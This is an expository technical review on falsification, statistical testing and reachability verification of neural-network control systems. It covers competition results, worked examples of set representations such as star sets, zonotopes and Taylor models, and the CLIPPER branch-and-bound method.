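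CRLFal's results are promising on conventional plants. One requirement is that a car with automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. With a budget of only 100 simulations, CRLFal found a violation in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average. Random sampling and two of the other tools found none with budgets of 1,500. On one of the hardest requirements, about the spacing of five cars in a line, CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten trials, after about 44 simulations. Its developers reported no results for either of the competition's neural network controllers.

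Testers can also save intermediate states and continue simulating from the most useful ones. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) uses robot motion-planning algorithms to build counterexamples from partial simulations. The paper reports better performance than the alternatives on a simulated obstacle-avoiding car controlled by a neural network.

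### Nine industrial systems

In 2022, Song and colleagues examined whether standard falsification tools worked on controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. They tested each of nine industrial models with its original controller and with one to four learned replacements, 23 in total. The replacements were trained with the algorithms PPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC and A2C.

The searches looked for violations of each system's hard safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance to the car ahead for 50 seconds. They used two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two optimisers each. Each search had 30 trials of up to 300 simulations. The table gives the best result of the four searches, as the number of trials out of 30 that found a violation. A high number means that violations were easy to find.

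| System | Original controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 16 | DDPG 1, TD3 25, SAC 9 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30, SAC 30 |
| Automatic parking | 0 | DDPG 30, TD3 30 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Rocket landing | 20 | DDPG 30 |
| Engine fuel control | 11 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30 |
| Wind turbine | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0 |
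| Steam condenser | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, A2C 0 |
| Water tank | 30 | DDPG 0, TD3 0 |

No search found a violation for 12 of the 23 learned controllers, compared with one of the nine originals. Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. On the *RQ2* page of their project website, they suggest that such controllers create more local minima and points without a gradient, where an optimiser can get stuck.

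However, a zero in the table may mean either that the search missed a violation or that there was none to find. On the same web page, Song and colleagues take the zeros for the chemical reactor as evidence that its learned controllers are good. In the steam condenser and the water tank, the original PID controllers overshot even in ordinary random runs, while the learned ones gave stable commands, so better control is a plausible explanation there too. The wind turbine results are harder to interpret because its learned controllers did worse on hard safety than the original in 100 random runs per controller, yet the searches falsified only the original.

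Cases where one optimiser succeeded and another failed on the same controller are better evidence of weak searching. On fuel control with PPO, the Nelder-Mead search in Breach found a violation in all 30 trials, after about seven simulations, while both optimisers in S-TaLiRo failed in all 30. Across the study, 19 controllers were falsified by at least one search. Nelder-Mead falsified 18 of these, and CMA-ES and simulated annealing 16 each. The fourth optimiser, SOAR, falsified 13, so using it alone would have missed nearly a third of the controllers with known violations.

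#### Combining learned and traditional controllers

Song and colleagues also built hybrid controllers for four of the systems. Some chose at random between the traditional and the learned controller, either every 0.1 seconds or every second. Others applied the average of the two commands. A scenario-dependent hybrid switched controllers based on the state of the plant, for example using the one that recovers faster whenever the error grew too large. The next table again gives the best success rate out of 30, so a lower number means a safer controller.

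| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Water tank | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 16 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| Best learned controller | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario-dependent hybrid | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Average of both commands | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random choice every 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice every 1 s | 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Song and colleagues recommend the scenario-dependent hybrid, which did best in most cases across all their measures. The falsification results alone don't support that choice. On cruise control and the chemical reactor, that hybrid was easier to falsify than the average or the fast random mixture. Most hybrids were harder to falsify than the traditional controller, but none was harder than the best learned controller on its own. On fuel control, the hybrid that switched at random every second was easier to falsify than the traditional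 controller. Song and colleagues attribute such failures to inconsistent control logic.

#### What changed afterwards

Newer tools use more information than the four searches of 2022, including surrogates, step-by-step rewards and proposals from language models. Some researchers test learned policies specifically. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines falsification with model checking, which exhaustively examines a simplified model of the policy's behaviour. It adds falsification because the check depends on how good the simplified model is and how completely the recorded runs cover the policy's behaviour.

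The yearly competition now also includes neural network controllers, but not the ones that Song and colleagues trained. Its results therefore can't show whether a stronger search would have falsified the 12 controllers that survived in 2022.

### The 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues describe a competition among eight tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams ran their tools on their own computers and submitted the inputs that led to violations, which the organisers checked independently where their software supported it. Each task had a free version, in which a tool could design its own input signals within stated limits, and a fixed version, in which the rules prescribed the signals' format.

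Two of the plants have a neural network controller, and neither network was trained by reinforcement learning. The magnet's network predicts the plant's next position as f + g·u, where u is the command and f and g depend on earlier measurements and commands. Setting the prediction equal to the reference, Ref, and solving for u gives u = (Ref − f)/g. MathWorks' *Introduction to Neural Network Control Systems* calls the controller "simply a rearrangement" of the plant model. Yaghoubi and Fainekos trained the steam condenser's network to imitate a known controller. It is a recurrent network, so it keeps some memory of earlier inputs.

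The magnet results below give the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials.

| Method | Free input | Fixed input |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) |
| ARIsTEO (linear surrogate) | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) |
| ATheNA (robustness plus an engineer's own measure) | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) |
| ForeSee (searches parts of the formula) | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) |
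| GLLMPro (language model) | not reported | 10 (158.2) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) |

The averages leave out failed trials, so ARIsTEO's 25.0 in the free version covers only its three successful trials. The organisers' checker didn't confirm the magnet results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA. In the free version, random sampling needed fewer simulations than any tool that succeeded in all ten trials. The task is therefore easy, and success on it is weak evidence of a good search. In the fixed version, all the tools were faster than random sampling. ATheNA was the fastest, but its developers had studied the model beforehand and configured the tool to favour a low reference value at 20 seconds.

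The tools differed more on a second magnet requirement, which raises the tolerance from 3 to 4 percent of the reference and adds the same small constant. In the free version, ForeSee found a violation in nine trials, after 326 simulations on average, while random sampling, ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo found none. In the fixed version, GLLMPro found a violation in all ten trials, ForeSee in five, random sampling in four and ARIsTEO in one.

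GLLMPro prompts GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, to suggest new inputs based on the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier runs. In the test of the car's speed limit of 120, the model's first suggestion violated the requirement in every trial. The prompt names the throttle and the brake, and full throttle without braking is the obvious thing to try, so this result is not very surprising. The benchmark is also about a decade old, so the model may have encountered it in training. The result for the wider magnet tolerance is more convincing because the violating sequence of reference values is harder to guess.

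On the steam condenser, every trial reported in 2026 failed to find a violation, with either kind of input. Yaghoubi and Fainekos had earlier found violations of the same requirement in all 50 of their attempts, with the steam flow confined to the same range. Their inputs could take any shape, so their result is most comparable with the free-input trials. Whatever the reason for the later failures, they are not evidence that this controller is safe.

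Khandait and colleagues name no winner, partly because many tools reported results for only some of the tasks.

### Estimating how often violations happen

Falsification looks for a single bad run, whereas a regulator or an insurer may want to know how common bad runs are. To estimate this, an engineer decides how likely each starting state and input is, draws n runs independently from that distribution, and counts violations. If p is the true probability of a violation and p̂ is the observed share, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that

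P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The inequality holds for any controller and any plant, because it uses only the fact that each run either violates the requirement or doesn't. For an error ε of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. An error of one percentage point is far too large for most safety requirements. Reducing it to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million.

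If no run violates the requirement, a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit. A controller with violation probability p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n. After 18,445 runs without a violation, this limit is about 0.016 percent. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million violates the requirement takes about 3 million runs without a violation.

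These formulas don't apply to the runs of a falsification search, because the optimiser chooses each input based on earlier results. A search of 1,500 simulations that finds no violation therefore does not show that p is below 0.2 percent. The formulas also don't apply to runs that were used to choose the controller. Suppose an engineer trains 20 controllers that each violate the requirement in 3 percent of runs, and tests each one on 100 runs. The chance that at least one passes every run is about 62 percent. An engineer who keeps that controller needs fresh runs to estimate its violation rate.

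The estimate also applies only to the distribution from which the runs came. The free and fixed versions of the magnet's first requirement differed only in how reference signals were generated. Random sampling found ten violations in 386 simulations of the free version, or about 2.6 percent, and ten in 2,772 of the fixed version, or about 0.36 percent. Neither rate predicts what would happen if an operator chose the reference. Similarly, drawing a cruise-controlled car's starting distance uniformly from a range gives a precise estimate for a mix of traffic that may not exist on any road.

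Part-X, an algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed to use the same simulations to search for violations and to estimate what share of the input space violates the requirement. It divides the space into regions, models the robustness in each and gives 95 percent bounds on the share. For the first magnet requirement, Khandait and colleagues list bounds of 48 to 88 percent with free inputs and 0 to 14 percent with fixed ones. For one of the car's gear-change requirements with fixed inputs, Part-X found violations in all ten trials, yet both bounds were zero. A run with clearly negative robustness normally has neighbours that also violate the requirement, so the true share is probably small but not zero. Engineers should treat these bounds with more caution than those from Hoeffding's inequality, because they depend on the fitted model. Part-X also gives an upper bound of zero for the steam condenser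 with free inputs.

### Rare violations

When violations are very rare, most random runs contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a cruise controller fails only if the car ahead brakes hard in three particular seconds, each with an independent probability of 0.01. The probability of failure is then 0.01³, or one in a million. An engineer can instead simulate hard braking with probability 0.5, so that one run in eight fails. Each failed run then gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, so the estimated probability of failure is 1/8 × 0.000008, which is still one in a million.

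With 1,000 such runs, the standard error is about 8 percent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 143 million runs for the same precision.

Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The engineer simulates a batch of runs, keeps the 10% with the lowest robustness, generates new runs by restarting or slightly varying the ones kept, and repeats the process. If there are six stages and the runs kept at the last stage are violations, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, again one in a million. With 1,000 runs at each stage, the estimate takes only 6,000 simulations.

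Both methods need a good idea of where failures are likely to occur. In the braking example, there might also be a failure that occurs only when the car ahead never brakes hard. The modified simulation makes such runs about eight times rarer than they would be on the road, so a modest number of runs could easily miss the failure, and the estimate would give no sign of this. Splitting can miss failures in the same way if the runs with the lowest robustness at an early stage don't lead to violations and the real violations start from runs that the method has discarded. Both methods also correct back to the original distribution, so any mistake in that distribution carries over to their estimates.

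### From no violation to safe

A search can miss violations that exist, so finding none is weak grounds for the common inference that a controller is safe. Simulated annealing found no violations on the steam condenser in 50 attempts, although violations existed. With the wider magnet tolerance and free inputs, ten random trials ran 15,000 simulations in total without finding a violation. By the rule above, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of a violation is 0.02 percent. That limit may well be correct for the signals sampled, but ForeSee found a violation in nine out of ten trials on the same problem.

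A failed search is stronger evidence that a controller is safe if the search usually detects violations that exist. Suppose a controller is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. If a search detects 90 percent of unsafe controllers, a failed search lowers the probability that this one is unsafe from 50 to about 9 percent. If it detects only one in 30, the probability falls only to 49 percent. The lower detection rate is realistic. On cruise control with DDPG, the most successful searches of Song and colleagues found a violation in one trial out of 30. A search with that success rate has a 36 percent chance of finding nothing in 30 trials, so a controller with zero out of 30 in their table could still have a violation that is equally hard to find.

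Engineers can learn more from a search that finds no failures if they measure its detection rate by running it on similar controllers with known faults. Using several optimisers that work in different ways also helps. The result is still a judgement about likelihood, because a search that samples a continuous space of inputs always leaves most of it untested.

A search that finds a failure is much easier to interpret than one that finds none. One counterexample disproves the claim that the simulated controller always meets its requirement, regardless of how the inputs are distributed or how the search found it. Other people can check the counterexample by running one simulation, and engineers can examine the run to see when the controller first made a poor choice. Such runs can also help repair the controller. Yaghoubi and Fainekos propose adding them to the training data, and Kundu and colleagues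 use decision trees to describe a whole region of inputs to retrain on.

After a test finds a counterexample, an engineer still has to decide what is at fault. In another test by Yaghoubi and Fainekos, the robustness was −0.00000077, a violation that could be smaller than the simulator's rounding errors. The magnet's rapidly moving reference suggests a problem with the permitted inputs rather than the controller. When the controller is at fault, retraining it changes its weights, which may change its behaviour everywhere, including in runs that it used to pass. The engineer therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as the one that failed.

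## Computing every state the closed loop can reach

A simulation follows one starting state at a time, so even millions of runs leave some starting states untested. Reachability analysis instead begins with the set of all permitted starting states and computes the sets of states that the closed loop could reach from them. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, then no run of the model from a permitted starting state is unsafe.

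The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop could be in at that time. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that computing it exactly is undecidable for nonlinear plants in general, which means no algorithm can do it in every case. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set but usually larger.

### One control period at a time

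Most tools go round the control loop with sets in place of single states. In the cruise-control scenario, the first set holds every permitted combination of positions and speeds for the two cars. The tool then repeats four steps for each control period:

1. Compute a set that contains every command the network could output for a state in the current set.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could pass through during the period, starting anywhere in the current set, under any of those commands and any permitted disturbance.
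3. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states.
4. Make the set of possible states at the end of the period the new current set.

After 50 periods, the tool has covered the five seconds of the requirement. If the plant must also reach a goal, the tool checks whether the whole reachable set lies inside the goal region at some time.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give a short proof that this procedure is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" for an unsafe model. Let Φ be the function that moves the closed loop forward by one period, R_k the true reachable set after k periods, and S_k the set that the tool computes. The two sets are equal at the start. If S_k contains R_k, then

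S_{k+1} ⊇ Φ(S_k) ⊇ Φ(R_k) = R_{k+1}

The first step holds because the tool can only enlarge the result, and the second holds because moving a larger set forward gives a set at least as large. By induction, the computed set contains the true one in every period up to the horizon. Proving safety without a time limit requires a different kind of proof, which uses a function of the state called a certificate.

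If the computed set overlaps an unsafe region, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the over-approximation added. Xie and Alanwar's method therefore returns PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and they write that UNKNOWN "carries no information". UNKNOWN occurs for unsafe plants and for safe ones whose computed sets are too large. Falsification can settle some of the unsafe cases, so it makes sense to run it as well.

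Some tools also leave out the motion within each period. They replace the plant's differential equation with a formula that calculates the state at each sampling instant from the state at the previous one. The proof then applies to the formula, which can behave differently from the original equation. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring with ẍ = −x oscillates with constant amplitude, but forward Euler integration, the formula Akinwande and colleagues use, makes the amplitude grow by 28 percent over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Xie and Alanwar use a more accurate formula and explain how to extend such a proof to the original equation by adding, at each step, a proven bound on the formula's error and another on the motion between the two instants.

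### A one-dimensional example

A plant with a single state variable is enough to show why reachability analysis is hard. Suppose the state one period later is

x⁺ = x + 0.5u, with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where the activation function ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The state x starts anywhere in [−1, 1].

The first ReLU term contributes −x when x is positive, the second contributes −x when x is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The network therefore always outputs u = −x, and the closed loop halves the state in every period. The true reachable set after one period is [−0.5, 0.5].

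The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Both ReLU terms lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 1]. Half of u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding that interval to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5] for x⁺. The computed set grows even though the state shrinks toward zero in every actual run.

The bound on u, [−1, 1], is exactly the range of the network's output, so a more precise network-only verifier would not have helped. The error comes from the final addition, which allows x = 1 to occur together with u = 1, although the network outputs −1 when x is 1. The computed set grows by half in every period, so a limit of |x| ≤ 2 becomes unprovable in the second period. After ten periods the computed bound is about ±58, while the true one is about ±0.001.

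Splitting the starting set at zero tightens the bound a little. On [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives u in [−1, 0] and x⁺ in [−0.5, 1]. The other half is a mirror image, so the two halves together give [−1, 1]. Finer splits tighten the bound further, and 20 equal pieces give [−0.55, 0.55]. But 20 pieces along each of the six state variables in the cruise-control plant would make 64 million boxes.

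To get the exact answer, the tool must also keep the relation between u and x. On [0, 1], the first ReLU outputs its input unchanged and the second outputs zero, so the tool can record the formula u = −x. Substituting it into the plant gives x⁺ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [0, 0.5]. The same calculation on [−1, 0] gives [−0.5, 0], and together the two intervals form [−0.5, 0.5].

### How tools represent sets

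Tools differ mainly in how they represent sets of states. The representation determines which relations between variables a tool can keep and how much memory and time it needs.

#### Star sets

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, used star sets. A star is the set of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the numbers α₁ to α_m satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear layer of the network changes only the centre and the vectors. At a ReLU whose input could have either sign, the star splits in two, and each part gets one more inequality. This is what the example above did at zero. The commands and the states use the same α's, so the relation between them survives when the tool combines the two in the plant equation.

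With a linear plant and a ReLU network, the result is exact, but a network with v neurons can produce up to 2^v stars in one pass, as Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. For three layers of 64 neurons, that is about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The actual number is usually far smaller because most neurons keep the same sign throughout a small set of inputs, but it can grow with every control period.

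Tran and colleagues tried the method on a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator. The controller outputs a braking command, and a second network converts the command and the car's speed into an acceleration. Two older methods, based on intervals and on polyhedra, lost the link between command and speed, and their sets became too large to be useful after two steps of 1/15 of a second. Exact star sets covered 50 steps in 831 seconds. A version that put a single box around all the stars after every step took 104 seconds and gave almost the same bounds. The box discards relations between one step and the next, but the stars still link speed and command within each step.

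They then raised the car's initial speed until they could no longer prove that it would always have enough time left for an emergency stop. With the obstacle 90 to 100 metres away, the proof succeeded at initial speeds up to 26 metres per second. They estimate that full braking stops the car from 35 metres per second in 49 metres. The proof may have failed at higher speeds because the controller brakes too gently or because the computed sets are too large, but the failure doesn't show which.

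A newer representation, the hybrid zonotope, adds binary variables so one object can describe many separate pieces. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of the representation grows in proportion to the total number of undecided ReLUs across all time steps. The paper limits this growth by replacing some of these ReLUs with looser bounds, but replacing all of them tends to make the sets too large.

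#### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope has the same formula as a star, but each α simply ranges from −1 to 1, without further inequalities. To avoid splitting, the tool replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line and an error band. If the input lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, Kochdumper and colleagues give the line a slope of h/(h − l). In the one-dimensional example, this gives

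ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25

and the corresponding line for ReLU(−x). The command is then u = −x ± 0.5, and the next state is x⁺ = 0.5x ± 0.25, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This is a single set instead of two, at the cost of some precision.

The calculation works only if the tool treats the x in the formula for u as the same x that appears in the plant equation. This is the central idea of *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023), which uses symbols shared between the network and the plant to preserve the linear dependencies, so that matching terms can cancel.

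Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the α's, such as α₁³α₂, so the set can be curved and need not be convex. Kochdumper and colleagues use them to replace each ReLU with a parabola. For inputs from −1 to 1, the parabola is 0.25(x + 1)², and the ReLU lies at most 0.25 below it, so the error band is half as wide as the one around the straight line. In the example, the squared terms of the two ReLUs cancel, leaving x⁺ = 0.5x ± 0.125 and a bound of ±0.625. The description of the set grows with each layer, so for deep networks the tool has to simplify it repeatedly, usually by merging terms, which enlarges the set.

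#### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error, such as 0.5x₀ + 0.1x₀² ± 0.01. The polynomial's variables are the starting state x₀ and the time, so the model describes where each starting state leads, to within the error, as well as the overall range. Wang and colleagues explain that Taylor models often cope better with large starting sets, strongly nonlinear plants and long horizons because they track dependencies across control periods. However, computing polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation.

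Taylor expansions can also fail on wide sets. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) looks smooth, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. On the interval from −1 to 1, Xie and Alanwar found that a degree-10 Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree makes this worse. They instead use a Chebyshev expansion, which fits the polynomial to the whole interval rather than its centre. At the same degree, its enclosure was 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Sigmoid functions that switch smoothly between control modes have the same problem, which worsens as the switch becomes sharper. If the closed loop contains only sums and products, the two methods give identical results.

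#### Linear bound propagation

The fastest network-only verifiers bound a function from below and above by two linear functions of the input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading tool of this kind works backwards through the network from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation with a line above it and a line below it. For a ReLU whose input x could be negative or positive, the upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over its input range, and the lower line is sx, where s can be any number from 0 to 1. Every choice of s gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for the one that gives the tightest bound.

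In the one-dimensional example, this method gives

x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5s)x + 0.25

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5s. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5, which is exact. This method is rarely exact for larger networks, but a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

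| Method | Computed range of x⁺ | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.5 | Very little |
| Intervals, split at zero | ±1 | Twice the work per split |
| Zonotope | ±0.75 | One new term per undecided ReLU |
| Polynomial zonotope | ±0.625 | Descriptions that grow with each layer |
| Linear bounds, best slope | ±0.5 (exact here) | A search for the slopes |
| Star sets | ±0.5 (exact) | Up to two sets per undecided ReLU |

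The ranking is specific to this example. On a plant with strong curvature, a polynomial zonotope could easily give a tighter result than linear bounds.

### Wrapping error

A tool can also lose precision through wrapping error, which comes from enclosing a set in a shape that doesn't fit it. Suppose the plant rotates its state by 45 degrees in each period, and the tool stores every set as an upright box. A square that has turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box √2 times as wide. In the next period the tool rotates this whole box and has to enlarge it again. After ten periods the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown.

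Shorter steps can make the overestimate worse when the rotated set is enclosed in an axis-aligned box after each step. For a square rotated through a quarter turn, two steps of 45 degrees double the box's width, while 90 steps of one degree multiply it by about 4.7. Zonotopes avoid the problem in this case because they can represent a rotated square exactly. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the poor results of early closed-loop tools largely to this effect, since those tools passed simple sets back and forth between a network verifier and a plant analyser.

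Another way to limit wrapping is to put boxes around the states less often. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), an earlier paper from the group behind CLIPPER, distinguishes concrete from symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability computes a box after every step and starts the next step from it. Symbolic reachability treats several steps as one calculation, so the final bounds depend directly on the starting state. In the one-dimensional example, it bounds two steps of the closed loop together as x⁺⁺ = 0.25x instead of enclosing the states after each step. Symbolic reachability gives tighter sets, but each calculation is larger because it contains a copy of the network and the plant for every step.

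### Branch-and-bound

If the bounds are too loose to prove a requirement, the tool can use branch-and-bound, which divides the problem and bounds each part separately. Linear bounds are tighter on smaller sets, and fewer ReLUs remain undecided. Only the parts not yet proved need further work.

Where the box is split makes a big difference. The simplest rule cuts the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that scores each side by multiplying its length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then cuts the side with the highest score. If the bound is 0.1x₁ + 5x₂, x₁ has a range of 10 and x₂ a range of 1, the scores are 1 and 5, so the tool cuts x₂ even though its range is shorter. Their verifier also searches for counterexamples before it starts splitting and again during splitting. It returns "verified" when every part has passed, "falsified" when it finds a counterexample,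 and "unknown" when time runs out.

#### How CLIPPER works

CLIPPER, the algorithm that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies branch-and-bound to the whole closed loop. It works as follows:

1. Unroll the loop into one large graph of calculations. For cruise control, the graph has 50 copies of the network and 50 copies of the plant. Its inputs are the starting state and the disturbances at every step.
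2. Put linear bounds on each undecided neuron and on each nonlinear term of the plant.
3. Propagate these bounds through the graph to bound the quantity that the requirement limits.
4. If the bound proves the requirement for this part of the problem, set the part aside. If a sampled run violates the requirement, stop and return that run.
5. Otherwise, choose the most promising split, add both halves to the list and continue until the list is empty.

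The new element is the treatment of the plant in step 2. CLIPPER first computes lower and upper bounds for each nonlinear term at the points of a grid. It then places one flat surface below all the lower bounds and another above all the upper ones. If L(p) is the lower bound at grid point p and a is the slope of the surface, the surface is a·x + b with

b = min over all p of (L(p) − a·p)

This slides the surface up until it touches the lowest point. The result is valid for any slope, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes of the plant's bounds the same way it tunes those of the neurons.

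Splitting the domain tightens these surfaces. For example, the best straight line above x² on [−1, 1] is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at x = 0. After a split at zero, the best line on the right half is x, which is too high by at most 0.25.

CLIPPER, a method by Akinwande and colleagues, bounds a coupled term such as speed times the cosine of the heading as one unit. They compared it with two conventional methods, which bound the cosine and the product separately and then combine the results. On a model of a car, the conventional methods gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume but took seven times as long. CLIPPER accepts looser bounds in each part so that it has time to examine more parts.

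CLIPPER can split the set of states at any point in the run as well as at the start. For instance, it could separate runs in which the car is going faster than 25 metres per second after two seconds from those in which it is slower, then bound each group separately for the rest of the run. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on the car and on a rotating rigid body, using 96 parts for each. The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than when CLIPPER split only the starting set, and the computation took 25 and 15 percent longer.

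CLIPPER chooses a split by estimating how strongly the final bound depends on each node of the graph. It can also split a neuron into its positive and negative cases, but it never did so on the standard benchmarks. In the car's network of 500 neurons, only seven could still be either positive or negative after the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. On benchmarks with small networks like these, the plant is evidently harder to bound than the controller. That could change with much larger networks, such as those that process camera images.

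CLIPPER starts with concrete reachability and switches to symbolic reachability at the steps where the check fails. It still reports each reachable set as an axis-aligned box, so wrapping error remains. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA, a tool that uses polynomial zonotopes, did better on vehicles that turn.

### Verifying a whole STL formula

The procedures so far check whether the system avoids a region or reaches one. Many STL requirements are more complicated, and checking one reachable set at a time can fail to verify even an "eventually" requirement. Suppose an object starts somewhere between −3 and 0, moves right at one unit per second, and must at some point be between 0 and 1. Every run does this within three seconds, but the reachable set is always three units wide, so it never fits inside the goal. The runs reach the goal at different times, and the sequence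 of sets does not record which states belong to the same run.

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, solve this by turning the formula itself into a neural network. The robustness of a run is a combination of minimums and maximums of its margins, and ReLUs can compute both exactly:

min(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

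For a = 5 and b = −1, this gives ½(4 − 0 − 6 − 0) = −1. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum, ½(4 − 0 + 6 + 0) = 5. The formula fixes all the weights, so they need no training.

The cruise-control requirement depends on the smallest of 51 margins, one for each sampling instant from 0 to 5 seconds. A tree of pairwise comparisons can find it with 50 minimum operations in six rounds. The magnet's recovery requirement is larger: with a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds, it covers 361 starting moments, each with 21 possible recovery times and 11 samples that must then lie within the tolerance. A network for this formula should therefore reuse intermediate results where possible.

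The complete network chains together a copy of the controller and a copy of the plant model for each step, followed by the network for the formula. Its input is the starting state, and its output is the robustness of the resulting run. The requirement holds for every permitted start if this output is always positive, so behaviour over time can be checked by analysing the output range of one large network.

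The reduction to a single ReLU network works only under certain conditions:

- The formula must have a bounded horizon, because the network needs a fixed number of copies.
- Each margin must be a linear function of the state, as in D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego.
- Time must advance in steps, so the proof does not cover violations between sampling instants.
- The controller must use ReLUs, and the plant model must be linear or a ReLU network itself.

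The cruise-control plant does not meet the last condition because its air drag depends on the square of the speed. An engineer could train a ReLU network to imitate the plant, but the proof would then apply only to the network.

For other plants and activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the robustness can change as the starting state changes. Suppose this constant is 4, and every permitted start lies within 0.05 of a simulated one. The robustness of any run can then differ by at most 0.2 from that of the nearest simulated run. If every simulated run has a robustness above 0.2, all the other runs satisfy the formula too. Here a finite number of simulations proves safety, but the number needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. Ten samples along each of six variables require a million runs.

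Linear bound propagation may require less computation. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe accepts minimums, maximums, products, sines and several smooth activation functions, so in principle it could bound the robustness of the cruise-control loop with the drag term included. The bounds would no longer be exact, and a long formula adds many more operations at which they can loosen.

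## What reachability tools can prove about current controllers

Each year, developers of reachability tools run them on a shared set of control loops in a friendly competition at the ARCH verification workshop. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA represents sets of states as polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes and Taylor models. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. All four ran on the same 64-core server, so their run times are comparable. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

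### Results on the shared benchmarks

The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed on seven of the benchmarks. A plain number means the tool proved the requirement for every permitted start. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and "undecided" means it could neither prove nor disprove the requirement.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
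|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violated (6.8) | violated (6.1) | violated (1.9) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller start set | undecided | not reported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | not reported | undecided |

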